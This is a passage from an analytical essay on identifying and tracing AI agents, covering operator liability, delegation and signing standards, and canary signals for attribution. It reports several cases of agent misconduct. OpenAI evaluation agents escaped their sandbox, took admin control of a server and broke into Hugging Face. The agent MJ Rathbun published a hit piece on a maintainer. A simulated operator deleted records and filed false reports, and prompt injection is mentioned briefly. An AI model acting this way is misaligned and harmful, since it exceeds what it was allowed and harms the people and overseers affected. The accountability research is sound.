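Software often leaves investigators better evidence than a police officer does, because an officer rarely writes down that he knows the rule he is about to break. Okamoto and colleagues examined 6,743 cases in which an agent recommended an uncertified supplier, and in 96% of them the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning. However, stated reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision, and some of the most compliant models were the most likely to break the rule without mentioning it.

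Who keeps the records also matters. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the platform. The researchers programmed this operator to delete records of its own agents' crimes and to file false reports against the others. All 55 of its false reports succeeded, and none of the 42 complaints about its agents did. When every organisation checked the signed record for itself, the same tricks failed. The experiment shows what a dishonest operator could do, but it doesn't measure how often operators would act this way. The Munich police had a similar conflict of interest when they investigated their own officers.

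### Who is the repeat offender?

A counterparty, which may itself be an AI agent, can refuse to deal with an agent it recognises. The models that Jung and colleagues tested took reputation into account. Those trained to reason cooperated 53 percentage points more often with opponents that had high public scores than with those that had low ones. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), another experiment found that gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents. But in *CoopEval* (2026), models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. An agent dealing with such models would do better to discard a good record and start again.

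Labels can also harm teamwork. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that teams split into factions and became less successful when agents saw labels naming their teammates' model families, even when the labels were false.

Anyone who wants to exclude a repeat offender must first decide what counts as the same offender. Suppose a thousand agents share one model, and two of them jam the same shop's website a week apart. The offender could be the instance, the configuration (the model together with its instructions, tools and memory), the model or the operator.

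An instance can be a repeat offender, but usually only within a single conversation. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

It is often better to track an agent's configuration than its individual instances. Anchor was a new instance in every run, yet it committed about 90% of all crimes in one study and 86% in another, while the other nine profiles rarely offended on the same model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a configuration goes wrong in one session out of 500. Separate records for each instance would show 499 clean histories and one first offence, so no instance would count as a repeat offender. A record for the configuration would show the pattern after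 a few thousand sessions, which a popular agent might complete in an hour, whereas Chicago needed years of complaints to tell bad officers from unlucky ones. However, an operator can change a configuration with a single edit, and Arbel and colleagues see no obvious point at which an altered agent becomes a new one.

The model matters too, as the gap between the Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol shows. But a shop that excluded a model would turn away every operator using it, most of whom had done nothing wrong. The operator lasts longest and can pay for the damage, although a large operator may also run millions of harmless agents.

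What somebody needs to identify depends on their goal. To stop an attack in progress, they need to find the instance. To decide whether to admit the next copy, they need to know its configuration, and to fix a fault that appears under many operators, they need to tell the model vendor. If an operator keeps deploying an agent it knows is faulty, the operator is the repeat offender.

### The officer's number or the department's liability?

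A police department's liability for its officers' conduct may be a better analogue for AI agents than an officer's number, even though an agent's identifier resembles that number. An agent's operator, like a police department, can pay damages, which most agents cannot. The operator also has more control over its agents than a police chief has over officers, because one change to the instructions can alter every copy at once.

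Model vendors can change even more about how agents behave. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of an incident from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation. The model involved began the attack again in 83% of replays, while newer Claude models did so in 0% to 13%. This shows that vendors can make such behaviour much rarer, but it doesn't show that liability was their reason.

The evidence from policing that this kind of pressure works is fairly thin. New York's police department changed its own policy, which changed how often it punished officers, but nobody measured whether the officers then behaved better. Chicago paid for lawsuits for years without replacing the few officers who cost it the most. A company may respond more strongly, since it pays from its own funds and can lose customers. An operator with no money, or one in another country, may not respond at all.

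There is also the practical objection that a group label, like the squad numbers in Munich, doesn't reveal which member is at fault. If an attacker has hijacked one copy of an agent out of a thousand and the shop can report only the operator's name, the operator has to search through all the copies or shut them all down. This is a good argument for identifying each copy, but the identifier need not be public. A session number that the shop can quote to the operator would be enough, and the agent need not carry it to other websites.

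Arbel and colleagues doubt that liability for operators will be enough. They compare punishing only operators to holding Wal-Mart liable for an employee who commits murder without punishing the employee. They propose an *algorithmic corporation*, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. The agents running it would have something to lose, because a fine would take away money and computing power they need for their goals.

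This might work on agents that plan ahead and protect their resources. It would have less effect on an agent like Anchor, which was instructed to value conflict for its own sake. Until somebody tests the idea, pressure on operators and vendors looks like the safer basis for a rule.

| Route | Human evidence | Does it transfer to AI agents? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring the actor | No controlled study of name tags; mixed results for cameras; public comment histories probably help | Uncertain for the agent, plausible for its operator and user | The agent takes the sanction into account, and the expected cost exceeds the gain |
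| Helping investigators | Identification helps, but many cases fail for lack of proof | Yes, and records may be better than for people | The records are complete, and the accused operator cannot alter them |
| Excluding repeat offenders | Removing the worst officers prevents a small share of misconduct | Partly | The label follows the configuration or operator and is costly to replace |
| Pressure on the organisation | Departments can change how often they punish; the effect on conduct is unmeasured | Probably, and perhaps more strongly | The operator is known, has money and is within reach of the law |

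## How would an agent prove which agent it is and for whom it acts?

An identifier is of little use to a shop, an investigator or a court if anyone can copy it. Most automated programs on the web identify themselves with a user-agent string, the kind of label that Perplexity declined to use for its Comet assistant. Any programmer can type in another program's string. Engineers have proposed several replacements, nearly all of which rely on digital signatures.

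A signer holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the signed text has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone holding a particular private key signed that exact text. It is harder to establish who holds the key and what they had the right to sign.

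Suppose Ana asks an AI agent to buy her a kettle for up to $50. Ana is the user, and the software company that runs the agent is the operator. The agent finds a kettle for $42 at a shop that has never dealt with Ana or the company. The shop may want to know who runs the agent and whether Ana agreed to the purchase, and Ana, the company or the shop may later need a record of the sale. No single standard covers all three needs.

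### Ana approves up to $50

Ana's part resembles something many people already do. *OAuth* is the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar without handing over a password. It has been around for nearly two decades, according to *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026), by a digital-identity consultant. For the kettle, the agent would send Ana to an *authorisation server*, run by a company that already knows her, such as her bank. She logs in there, sees that the agent wants to spend up to $50, and approves. The server then gives the agent a *token*, a statement of what she approved, which might contain the following:

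| Content of the token | In Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Who signed it | Her bank |
| Whose authority it carries | Ana, or a code that stands for her |
| Who may use it | The agent |
| Where it is valid | The bank's payment service |
| What it allows | Purchases up to $50 |
| When it expires | Midnight |
| Which key goes with it | A fingerprint of the agent's public key |

Basic OAuth grants broad permissions, such as reading a calendar, so several of these lines depend on later extensions. Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry details such as an amount and a currency. Token Exchange adds a field for whoever is acting on another person's behalf. DPoP ties the token to the agent's key, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted all three.

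In the simplest arrangement, the agent presents the token to the bank and the bank pays the shop $42. The shop sees a payment, much as it does with a card, and never reads the token. That is probably enough for most kettle sales. But a shop that worries about disputed charges may want to check Ana's approval itself, which requires a statement it can read from an issuer it trusts.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed extending OAuth with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, as when somebody signs in to a website with an existing account, and another describes the agent. The third, a delegation token, refers to both and states what the agent may do for the user. The shop can then check that the agent it is dealing with has Ana's approval and hasn't merely learned her name.

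*Verifiable credentials* can also carry the same approval. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parties involved. The issuer (here the bank) signs a claim, such as "this agent may spend $50 for a customer." The holder (the agent) stores the credential and presents it when asked. The verifier (the shop) checks the bank's signature and can check a public registry to see whether the bank has withdrawn the credential. The shop needs only the bank's public key and a reason to trust the bank, not an account there.

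The credential also has to name the agent, and many designs do this with a *decentralised identifier*, a string that the operator generates from a public key without asking a registrar. Looking up the identifier returns a document containing the key, so the agent can show that the identifier is its own by signing a message with the matching private key. Ramil and colleagues prefer this to centrally issued names such as email addresses, because operators copy and retire agents very quickly, on platforms that share no registrar. However, they also assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. The shop therefore can't tell from the identifier alone whether to trust the agent, and has to rely entirely on the bank that signed the credential.

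Neither a token nor a credential shows that Ana wanted this particular kettle. If a malicious web page tricks her agent into buying a $49 gift card, the approval is still valid. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which is meant to narrow this gap with signed statements called *mandates*. A cart mandate records the exact items and price, and Ana signs it if she is there to check the basket. If she is away, she signs an intent mandate beforehand that describes what the agent may buy and on what conditions. An intent mandate for "a kettle for under $50" would rule out the gift card, but it would still allow the agent to buy a bad kettle.

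### The shop checks who sent the request

The bank's statement concerns Ana's money, but the shop may also want to recognise whoever runs the agent, even when the agent is only looking at prices. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the main proposal for this, usually called Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

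Existing methods of identifying agents are inadequate. Even an honest agent that uses an ordinary browser may send a misleading user-agent string so that websites display properly. Operators can publish lists of their IP addresses, but a company that rents cloud servers uses addresses that belong to someone else. Sharing a secret password with every website would be impractical, and the password would become less secure with each website added.

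Under Web Bot Auth, the agent's software adds three lines to each request. One contains the signature. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the signature's creation and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the key. The last gives the web address where the operator publishes its public keys.

When the request arrives, the shop downloads the list of keys from that address over an encrypted connection, finds the key with the matching fingerprint and checks the signature. It can keep the list for later requests. By default the list is at a reserved location on the operator's domain, so whoever controls the domain vouches for the keys. The shop and the operator need no previous relationship, which is a big advantage for an agent that may visit thousands of shops.

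The signature need not cover the whole request:

| Part of the request | Must the signature cover it? | Effect on Ana's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's host name, or the full address of the page | Yes, one or the other | A signature made for this shop fails at another |
| The address of the public keys | Yes | Nobody can attribute the signature to a different operator |
| Creation and expiry times | Yes | The signature stops working, ideally within 24 hours |
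| The type of request and the page | Optional | Without them, the signature also fits other pages at the shop |
| The body | Optional | Without it, the signature also fits a different order |

Leaving the body out of the signature makes sense for most automated traffic, which only fetches pages. Meunier and Major did not want to make every agent compute a digest of the body (a short fingerprint of its contents) before sending it. But in a purchase, the item, quantity and delivery address are usually in the body. A signature that covers only the shop's name would still be valid if the order were changed to three kettles. A careful shop should therefore refuse the order until the agent sends a signature that also covers the body, and the proposal includes a standard way to ask for one.

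A valid signature proves that somebody who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major say that it does not reveal who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. They aim to make honest operators recognisable from one visit to the next. An operator can replace its keys without changing its address, and so keep a good reputation. The protocol does not stop it from abandoning the address and setting up a new one, so the operator decides how durable its identity is, in the sense used earlier for comment sections.

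Signatures are still a considerable improvement over the user-agent string. A shop that blocks "KettleBot" by its user-agent string because of an impostor's requests also blocks the real KettleBot. With signatures, the shop can block or slow down the party that controls the address. The shop still can't tell who sent an unsigned request, which may come from a person, from an agent whose operator never adopted the system, or from somebody who is hiding.

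Some proposals attach more information to the address. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which an operator would state an agent's identity, its purpose, how often it expects to send requests, and its keys. This could have helped the shop flooded by the price monitor, because its engineers would have known what the agent was meant to do. But the operator writes the file, so the shop would have to trust the operator's description. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same signature standard but has Visa vouch for the agents it has approved. A shop that already relies on Visa for payment may find this more useful than an unknown operator's description of its own agent.

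### From a web address to a company

If something goes wrong with the order, the shop may want a company it can bill or sue, and a domain name doesn't always lead to one. The financial industry already uses the *Legal Entity Identifier* (LEI) for this purpose, a 20-character code that refers to one registered company or other organisation. Anyone can look up an LEI in a public database, but as with a user-agent string, anyone can also quote another company's.

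The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the system, therefore also supports a *verifiable LEI*. GLEIF authorises certain firms to check a company and sign a credential containing its code. The company can then sign credentials for people who act for it. The shop follows the signatures back from the individual to the company, then to the issuer and finally to GLEIF, so it needs to trust only GLEIF at the outset. In *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, McConvey (2026) reports that a 2026 GLEIF paper proposes verifiable organisational identity as a basis for payments by agents. The shop would learn who sent the agent, what it may do and for how long.

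This suits a company's purchasing agent better than Ana's, because she is a private person without an LEI. Most small businesses don't have one either. An LEI could still identify the company that runs her agent, while the bank vouches for her. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home would need something else.

A registry could cover these cases. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and regulatory bodies. An agent would register with a third party, which would record the responsible person or company and issue a pairwise pseudonym. The shop would see only the pseudonym but could ask the registry to trace it if necessary. The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, containing its scope of authority and a "bill of materials" that lists its underlying AI models, the tests it has undergone and its provider.

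The shop could then ignore the agent's identity, confirm that the pseudonym exists, or request parts of the profile. Ignoring identity is probably sensible for a $42 kettle when the payment has already cleared. A bank opening an account for an agent would want to check much more. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could begin without new legislation, but they leave open who would run the registries and who would make sure that they check registrants properly. Without proper checks, a pseudonym could lead to a false name and be useless for tracing.

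All three approaches identify whoever is responsible for the agent without requiring the shop to know Ana's name. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) notes that a service can establish that an agent is authorized to do something without knowing who authorized it.

### Copies, sub-agents and new models

So far Ana's purchase has involved one agent with one key. But an operator can start a thousand copies of the agent with the same private key, and all their signatures will be valid. Web Bot Auth doesn't distinguish between the copies, since it is meant to identify the service that sends the requests. Meunier and Major advise operators to give separate keys to agents they want to tell apart, but they don't require a key for each session.

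OAuth has a problem similar to Web Bot Auth's. Flanagan reports that engineers at the IETF's November 2026 meeting discussed how, in OAuth, people have not always distinguished between a piece of software and one running instance of it.

Chan and colleagues designed IDs for individual instances of AI systems. Each ID contains an identifier and *attributes*, which can be any information about the agent. The identifier has two parts, one shared by all instances of the system and one unique to the instance. They suggest starting with three attributes: a system card (the developer's description of the system and its testing), a database of incidents, and links to the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

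They also worked out what should happen to the ID when an agent changes:

| What happens | What happens to the ID |
|---|---|
| A user reopens a saved session | The session keeps its ID |
| A user regenerates an answer, and both versions carry on | Each version gets its own ID, linked to the original |
| Several agents combine into one | The combined agent gets a new ID, linked to its parts |
| Somebody trains the model further | The system part changes, with a link to the old one |

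These rules work only if the company hosting the agent notices the change. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session and get much the same agent, with no link to the old one. The host could detect this by comparing the contents of the user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues think that might be justified only where the stakes are high. A user can also combine agents from two companies on a home computer without either company knowing.

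A signature on an ID shows that the host issued it and that nobody altered it, but not that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Another agent could attach a genuine ID to its own messages. Chan and colleagues suggest tying the ID cryptographically to each output, as existing standards do with a photograph and its statement of origin.

Changing an agent's model can also invalidate an approval. Suppose Ana approves the $50 on Monday, the operator switches to a newer model overnight, and the agent buys the kettle on Tuesday. With signed requests, the shop would not notice the switch, because the operator's address is the same. Under Chan and colleagues' rules, the system part of the ID should change, so an approval that names the old ID would no longer match. The operator would have to ask Ana again, or the approval would have to name the operator instead of the instance. Asking again would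 be a nuisance for a kettle but reasonable for an agent that can move a company's savings.

Both methods depend on the operator being honest about the change. Ramil and colleagues worry about an operator that registers an agent, builds a good reputation and then secretly replaces the model with a malicious one. They propose tying the agent's identity to a *hash* of the model (a short fingerprint computed from its files) and keeping a record of how the agent normally performs. If its behaviour stops matching the registered model, the system raises an alarm.

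The hash alone would not be enough, because an operator can register one model and run another. Special hardware can help prove which software a computer is running, but Ramil and colleagues left it out so that their design would work on ordinary machines. The shop would then depend mainly on the behavioural check, which may be unreliable for agents built on language models. Their behaviour varies a good deal with their instructions, and a malicious copy could act normally until it received a valuable order.

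Sub-agents complicate the approval as well as the identity. Ana's agent might give the search to one sub-agent and the payment to another, perhaps run by a different company. Token Exchange can already record this chain of delegation, because the field for the current actor can contain the previous actor, and so on back to the first. However, under the standard, the earlier actors are information only, and a service is not supposed to use them to decide whether to grant access.

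*Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes a requirement that each step in a delegation chain should only be able to narrow the authority. With most existing tokens, only the issuer's own policy enforces this, so an outside shop cannot verify it from the token. The shop also has to judge an approval that another organisation issued, usually without an agreement between the two.

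Narrowing each step is still not enough for a budget. Suppose Ana's agent gives two sub-agents $30 each. Both amounts are below $50, so each step has narrowed the authority, but together the sub-agents can spend $60. If b₁, b₂ and so on are the sub-agents' budgets, the rule has to be

b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ $50

and not merely that each b is at most $50. Copies have the same effect, since ten copies holding the same $50 credential could spend $500 at ten shops if each shop checked only the signature. A signature cannot keep count, so somebody has to keep a running total. Ana's bank is the obvious choice because every payment goes through it. This is a good reason to keep the payment provider involved in each purchase, even if a credential would in principle let the shop manage without it.

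### The sale goes on record

After the sale, the shop has an order and a payment, the operator has a log of what its agent did, and Ana may have a chat in which she asked for a kettle. These records are hard to match if they use different names for the same event. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes giving the whole task a common trace number. Every request would include that number, the identity of the agent and, where relevant, of the party it acts for, as well as references to earlier events.

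Each participant would then record its own part. Ana's software would record what she asked for and approved, the agent's software would record its actions and any work it handed to sub-agents, and the shop would record the order. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Linked records would show at which step the request for a cheap flight was not passed on or followed, and so whom to ask for a refund.

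Kühlewind and Birkholz want the store of records to be logically separate from the agent, because an agent's own log cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. A participant could also submit records to a *transparency log*, which returns a signed receipt that makes it hard to deny later that the record existed. The receipt doesn't show that the record was true. Separate accounts from Ana, the operator and the shop help expose a false record, because it is likely to conflict with the others. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow each agent's operator to run its own store, which is simpler but requires more trust in the operator.

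### Which parts are standards?

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. A working group may adopt a draft that attracts enough interest, revise it and eventually publish it as a standard. An individual draft may therefore look official but have no backing beyond its authors. Flanagan makes the same point about the many agent proposals that the OAuth group discussed in autumn 2026.

| Part of the purchase | Status in early December 2026 |
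|---|---|
| OAuth and the three extensions described above | Adopted IETF standards |
| HTTP Message Signatures, the general method for signing web requests | Adopted IETF standard |
| Verifiable credentials and decentralised identifiers | Adopted standards of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) |
| Legal Entity Identifier | Adopted international (ISO) standard; GLEIF sets the rules for the verifiable version |
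| Web Bot Auth, which applies signed requests to bots | IETF working-group draft |
| Agent cards, delegation across organisations, linked audit records | Individual drafts |
| Agent Payments Protocol, Trusted Agent Protocol | Specifications launched by companies |
| Instance-level IDs, three linked tokens, model fingerprints, agent registry | Research and workshop proposals |

The general-purpose tools in the table are mature, but most of the parts specific to agents are not. Web Bot Auth is among the furthest along, but its details may still change. Its first version as a working-group document appeared on 1 September 2026, according to the history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

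Another IETF group, WIMSE, works on identities for running pieces of software, which could give each copy of an agent its own key. In July its draft on these credentials was in "last call", the group's final round of comments, and the remaining objections concerned details, according to the IETF meeting notes. The group is also describing how existing standards could be used together for AI agents.

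Other engineers would rather extend OAuth or write something new. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two independent proposals for authorising agents, both called AAuth. One, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. The other, by Dick Hardt, takes a different approach and has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. Operators and shops could end up supporting different systems, and Ana's agent might then hold a valid approval that the shop's software can't read.

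Linked audit records are at an earlier stage. In July, the IETF turned down a first request for a session on them, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). It then held an AUDIT "birds of a feather" session at its November meeting in San Francisco, to find out whether there was enough support and a clear enough task for a new working group. The agenda set aside 30 of the 90 minutes to discuss the scope and a draft charter, and it barred presentations of proposed solutions. An agreed format for the record of Ana's purchase is therefore probably a long way off.

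In April, the W3C's credentials community group saw a demonstration of MCPI, a framework for agent identity and delegation, according to *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). Community groups discuss and develop ideas but do not set W3C standards. The group also adopted a rule at that meeting banning bots from its mailing list.

NIST, the US standards agency, has mainly contributed guidance on digital identity rather than internet protocols. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 on applying existing identity standards to software and AI agents. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future*, a post on the agency's blog, that AI agents need a strong identity foundation. Neither document is a standard or requires shops or operators to do anything.

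Payment networks can move faster because they already have contracts with banks and shops, and can add an agent identification scheme to the terms. They also have a commercial reason to prevent fraud. But a payment scheme covers only agents that pay. The price monitor that filled thousands of baskets and abandoned them never reached the checkout, so such a scheme might not have identified it.

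## How can a harmful act be traced to its operator afterwards?

Signatures identify only agents whose operators choose to sign. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, and for four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, neither company realised that the agents were OpenAI's. Both have since published accounts of how they found out.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got past these controls on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material useful for the test, and got in by exploiting flaws in its systems and using login credentials that other people had left exposed on the web.

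| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | | Agents in the evaluation reach the internet |
| 11–13 | Agents take over part of its production systems | |
| 16 | Announces the attack | |
| 17 | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face |
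| 21 | | Announces that its models carried out the attack |

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about the attack as a possible victim. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows roughly what the company knew by then. It had used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it had not attributed the attack to anyone. It did not know which model the agents used, or even whether a vendor hosted that model or the attacker ran it privately.

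OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face partly by luck. The alert of 19 July was about an attempt by agents to take over parts of OpenAI's research systems, and at first nothing suggested that Hugging Face was involved. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company has said when Hugging Face first noticed that name or whether anyone there recognised it, so Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI on its own.

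OpenAI was both the operator and the model vendor, so it held records of what its agents had done and of their calls to the model. It also had warnings before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents that were scanning its internal network, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings could have led to a faster response. It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

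The day after the match, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. A less open company could have kept quiet, and Hugging Face might then have taken much longer to learn who had attacked it.

### An operator who stayed anonymous

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project requires any new code to involve a human who understands the change. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, using personal information it had found online and some details it had made up.

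Shambaugh could see nearly everything the agent did in public, including its blog, its comments and its proposed changes to other projects. According to activity data he published, the attack appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night. This suggests that most of the activity was automated, but it does not show who started the software.

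In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explained that the agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install at home. He thought finding the computer it ran on was impossible in practice, but that may be too strong, because GitHub, where the agent had its account, presumably held some information about whoever opened it. Chocron and colleagues think platform records and legal process are good enough for a single incident. Still, a lawsuit is a lot to ask of a volunteer who wants to know who is behind a blog post. Days after the attack, Shambaugh reported that nobody had claimed the agent and that it was still active.

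He asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if necessary. To rule out impostors, he wanted anyone who claimed to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account without revealing a name, as a digital signature can.

Someone came forward anonymously and demonstrated control of the agent by publishing on its blog. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account of what this person told him. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in scientific programming, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent had switched between several models from several vendors, so no vendor saw all of its activity. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

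This is attribution only in a weak sense. Shambaugh got some answers and the agent stopped, but he still had no publicly known person to hold responsible. He found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them.

Shambaugh also could not check the operator's story. He put the chance that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was only pretending to be an agent at 5%. Much depends on the agent's instruction file, which included the line "Don't stand down." The agent could edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when that line appeared. A dated history of the file could have shown when it changed and perhaps who changed it. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted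 the machine the agent ran on, so such a history may no longer exist.

### A signal that both sides can find

Hugging Face and Shambaugh both had detailed evidence of what an agent had done, but no account to connect it to. The model vendor has the account in its logs, but cannot tell which of many thousands of sessions harmed somebody.

In May 2026, Chocron and colleagues proposed a way to connect the two kinds of record. When an agent reads a web page or a message, some of that content usually ends up in the input to its model, and so in the vendor's logs. If someone plants an unusual signal in the content, the vendor can search its logs for it. The researchers call this signal a *canary*.

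Suppose a shop wants to trace the price-monitoring agent that is flooding its website with requests. The shop reports the problem to an authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, that has a standing arrangement with model vendors. This party has the shop add an invented reference code, say RMA-7T4Q19, to a product page that the agent keeps visiting. The shop's server records that the agent fetched the page at 14:03. The authorised party then asks each vendor to search its logs from 14:02 to 14:04 for the code. A vendor that finds the code can identify the session and the account, then warn the operator, suspend the account, or hand over the customer's details if the law requires it.

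The narrow time window keeps the search small, because the vendor has to examine only the sessions that were active then. The vendor also runs the search itself, so the authorised party does not see other customers' sessions. Unlike most identification systems that engineers are developing for agents, this one does not require the operator to register, sign anything or even know about it.

An exact code can get lost even if nobody is trying to hide. A voice agent may mishear it, and a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising the page. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals that combine several features, such as a conversation's topic and tone or a page's purpose and layout. A single feature, such as an angry caller, would match far too many sessions, so the authorised party secretly picks *k* features at random from a longer list and works all of them into the content.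 The vendor's software scores each session and reports any in which it finds at least *m* of the *k* features.

### How well did it work?

The researchers tested the protocol in three settings. The first used about 200,000 synthetic conversations between an agent and a person. The second used real web pages, with signals planted in 10,000 of them. In the third, an agent tried to break into fifteen practice websites built for the study. No vendor took part, so the researchers searched their own data instead of a vendor's logs.

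The software recovered every exact code in the conversations and in the practice websites' responses. On ordinary web pages, whether a code was kept depended on its position and on how the agent's software processed the page. Simple text extraction kept nearly all the visible codes. Extraction by a language model kept fewer, but it still kept each visible code in the main results more than 60% of the time.

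Combinations of features also did well at first sight. These results are for five planted features:

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions or pages found | Unmarked ones matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Practice websites | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

But a vendor would be looking for one session among many. Suppose 10,000 conversations are active in the time window and one of them belongs to the agent. At a false-match rate of 1.5%, about 150 innocent sessions would match too. The chance that a particular matching session is the right one would be only

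0.964 ÷ (0.964 + 0.015 × 9,999) ≈ 0.6%

At the rate for web pages, more than 1,000 innocent accounts would match. A vendor that suspended every matching account would do far more harm than most agents do.

When the researchers used stricter settings, planting nine features and requiring six, they still found 79% of the marked conversations, and the false-match rate fell to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent sessions in this example. The authorised party could also plant a second set of features later and keep only the sessions that match both times. With the original settings, that would cut the number of innocent sessions from 150 to about two and still find the right one 93% of the time, if errors in the two searches were independent. They probably wouldn't be fully independent, because some customers' conversations will naturally contain more of the listed features than others.

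Chocron and colleagues describe the search result as a ranked list for the vendor's staff to review, which seems the right way to use it. Like the squad numbers in Munich, the list narrows the search, but somebody still has to examine the remaining suspects. An exact code is much better if it survives, because an unrelated session is extremely unlikely to contain the same random string.

The rates in the table may also make the method look somewhat better than it is. In two of the settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the software more text to search for features, and the researchers did not test examples of equal length. The rate for the practice websites is based on only 150 unmarked sessions, so one false match changes it by about 0.7 percentage points.

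### Which agents could it trace?

The protocol works only if a vendor hosts the model, because somebody who runs a model on their own computer leaves no vendor logs to search. This exception matters because openly available models have become good enough for demanding work. Hugging Face used one of them, GLM-5.2, on its own machines to analyse the July attack after commercial models refused to process the attack data.

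The vendor also has to cooperate and search honestly. A vendor may have no legal duty to answer, may be in a country that ignores the request, or may have deleted the logs. In the Hugging Face case, the vendor would have been searching for evidence against itself. Even a helpful vendor can name only the account holder, which may be a software firm with thousands of customers of its own. The protocol is also less reliable against operators who try to defeat it than against careless ones.

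Finally, somebody must be able to place content where the agent will read it. This would have been easy with MJ Rathbun, which read and answered comments on its programming work. A maintainer could have put a code in a comment, and the authorised party could have asked each of the large vendors to search for it. Because the agent switched between models, several vendors might each have found part of its activity. Placing a code is harder when an agent moves from victim to victim, since the authorised party has to guess where it will go next. A wrong guess wastes effort but does not implicate anyone innocent.

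The match between OpenAI and Hugging Face worked in much the same way, though by accident. The stolen credentials were long, unique strings that turned up in both companies' investigations. Hugging Face had already started replacing its credentials when it announced the attack on 16 July. It could perhaps have sent some of the cancelled credentials to the main vendors that day and asked them to search their logs. This might have saved four days, but only if OpenAI had searched the logs of its internal evaluations as well as those of its customers.

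### What should an audit trail record?

Whoever finds the account still needs to establish what the agent did and why. Existing logs are often poorly suited to this because their designers assumed that an identifiable human would be behind each action, according to *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a workshop summary from the Institute for Security and Technology.

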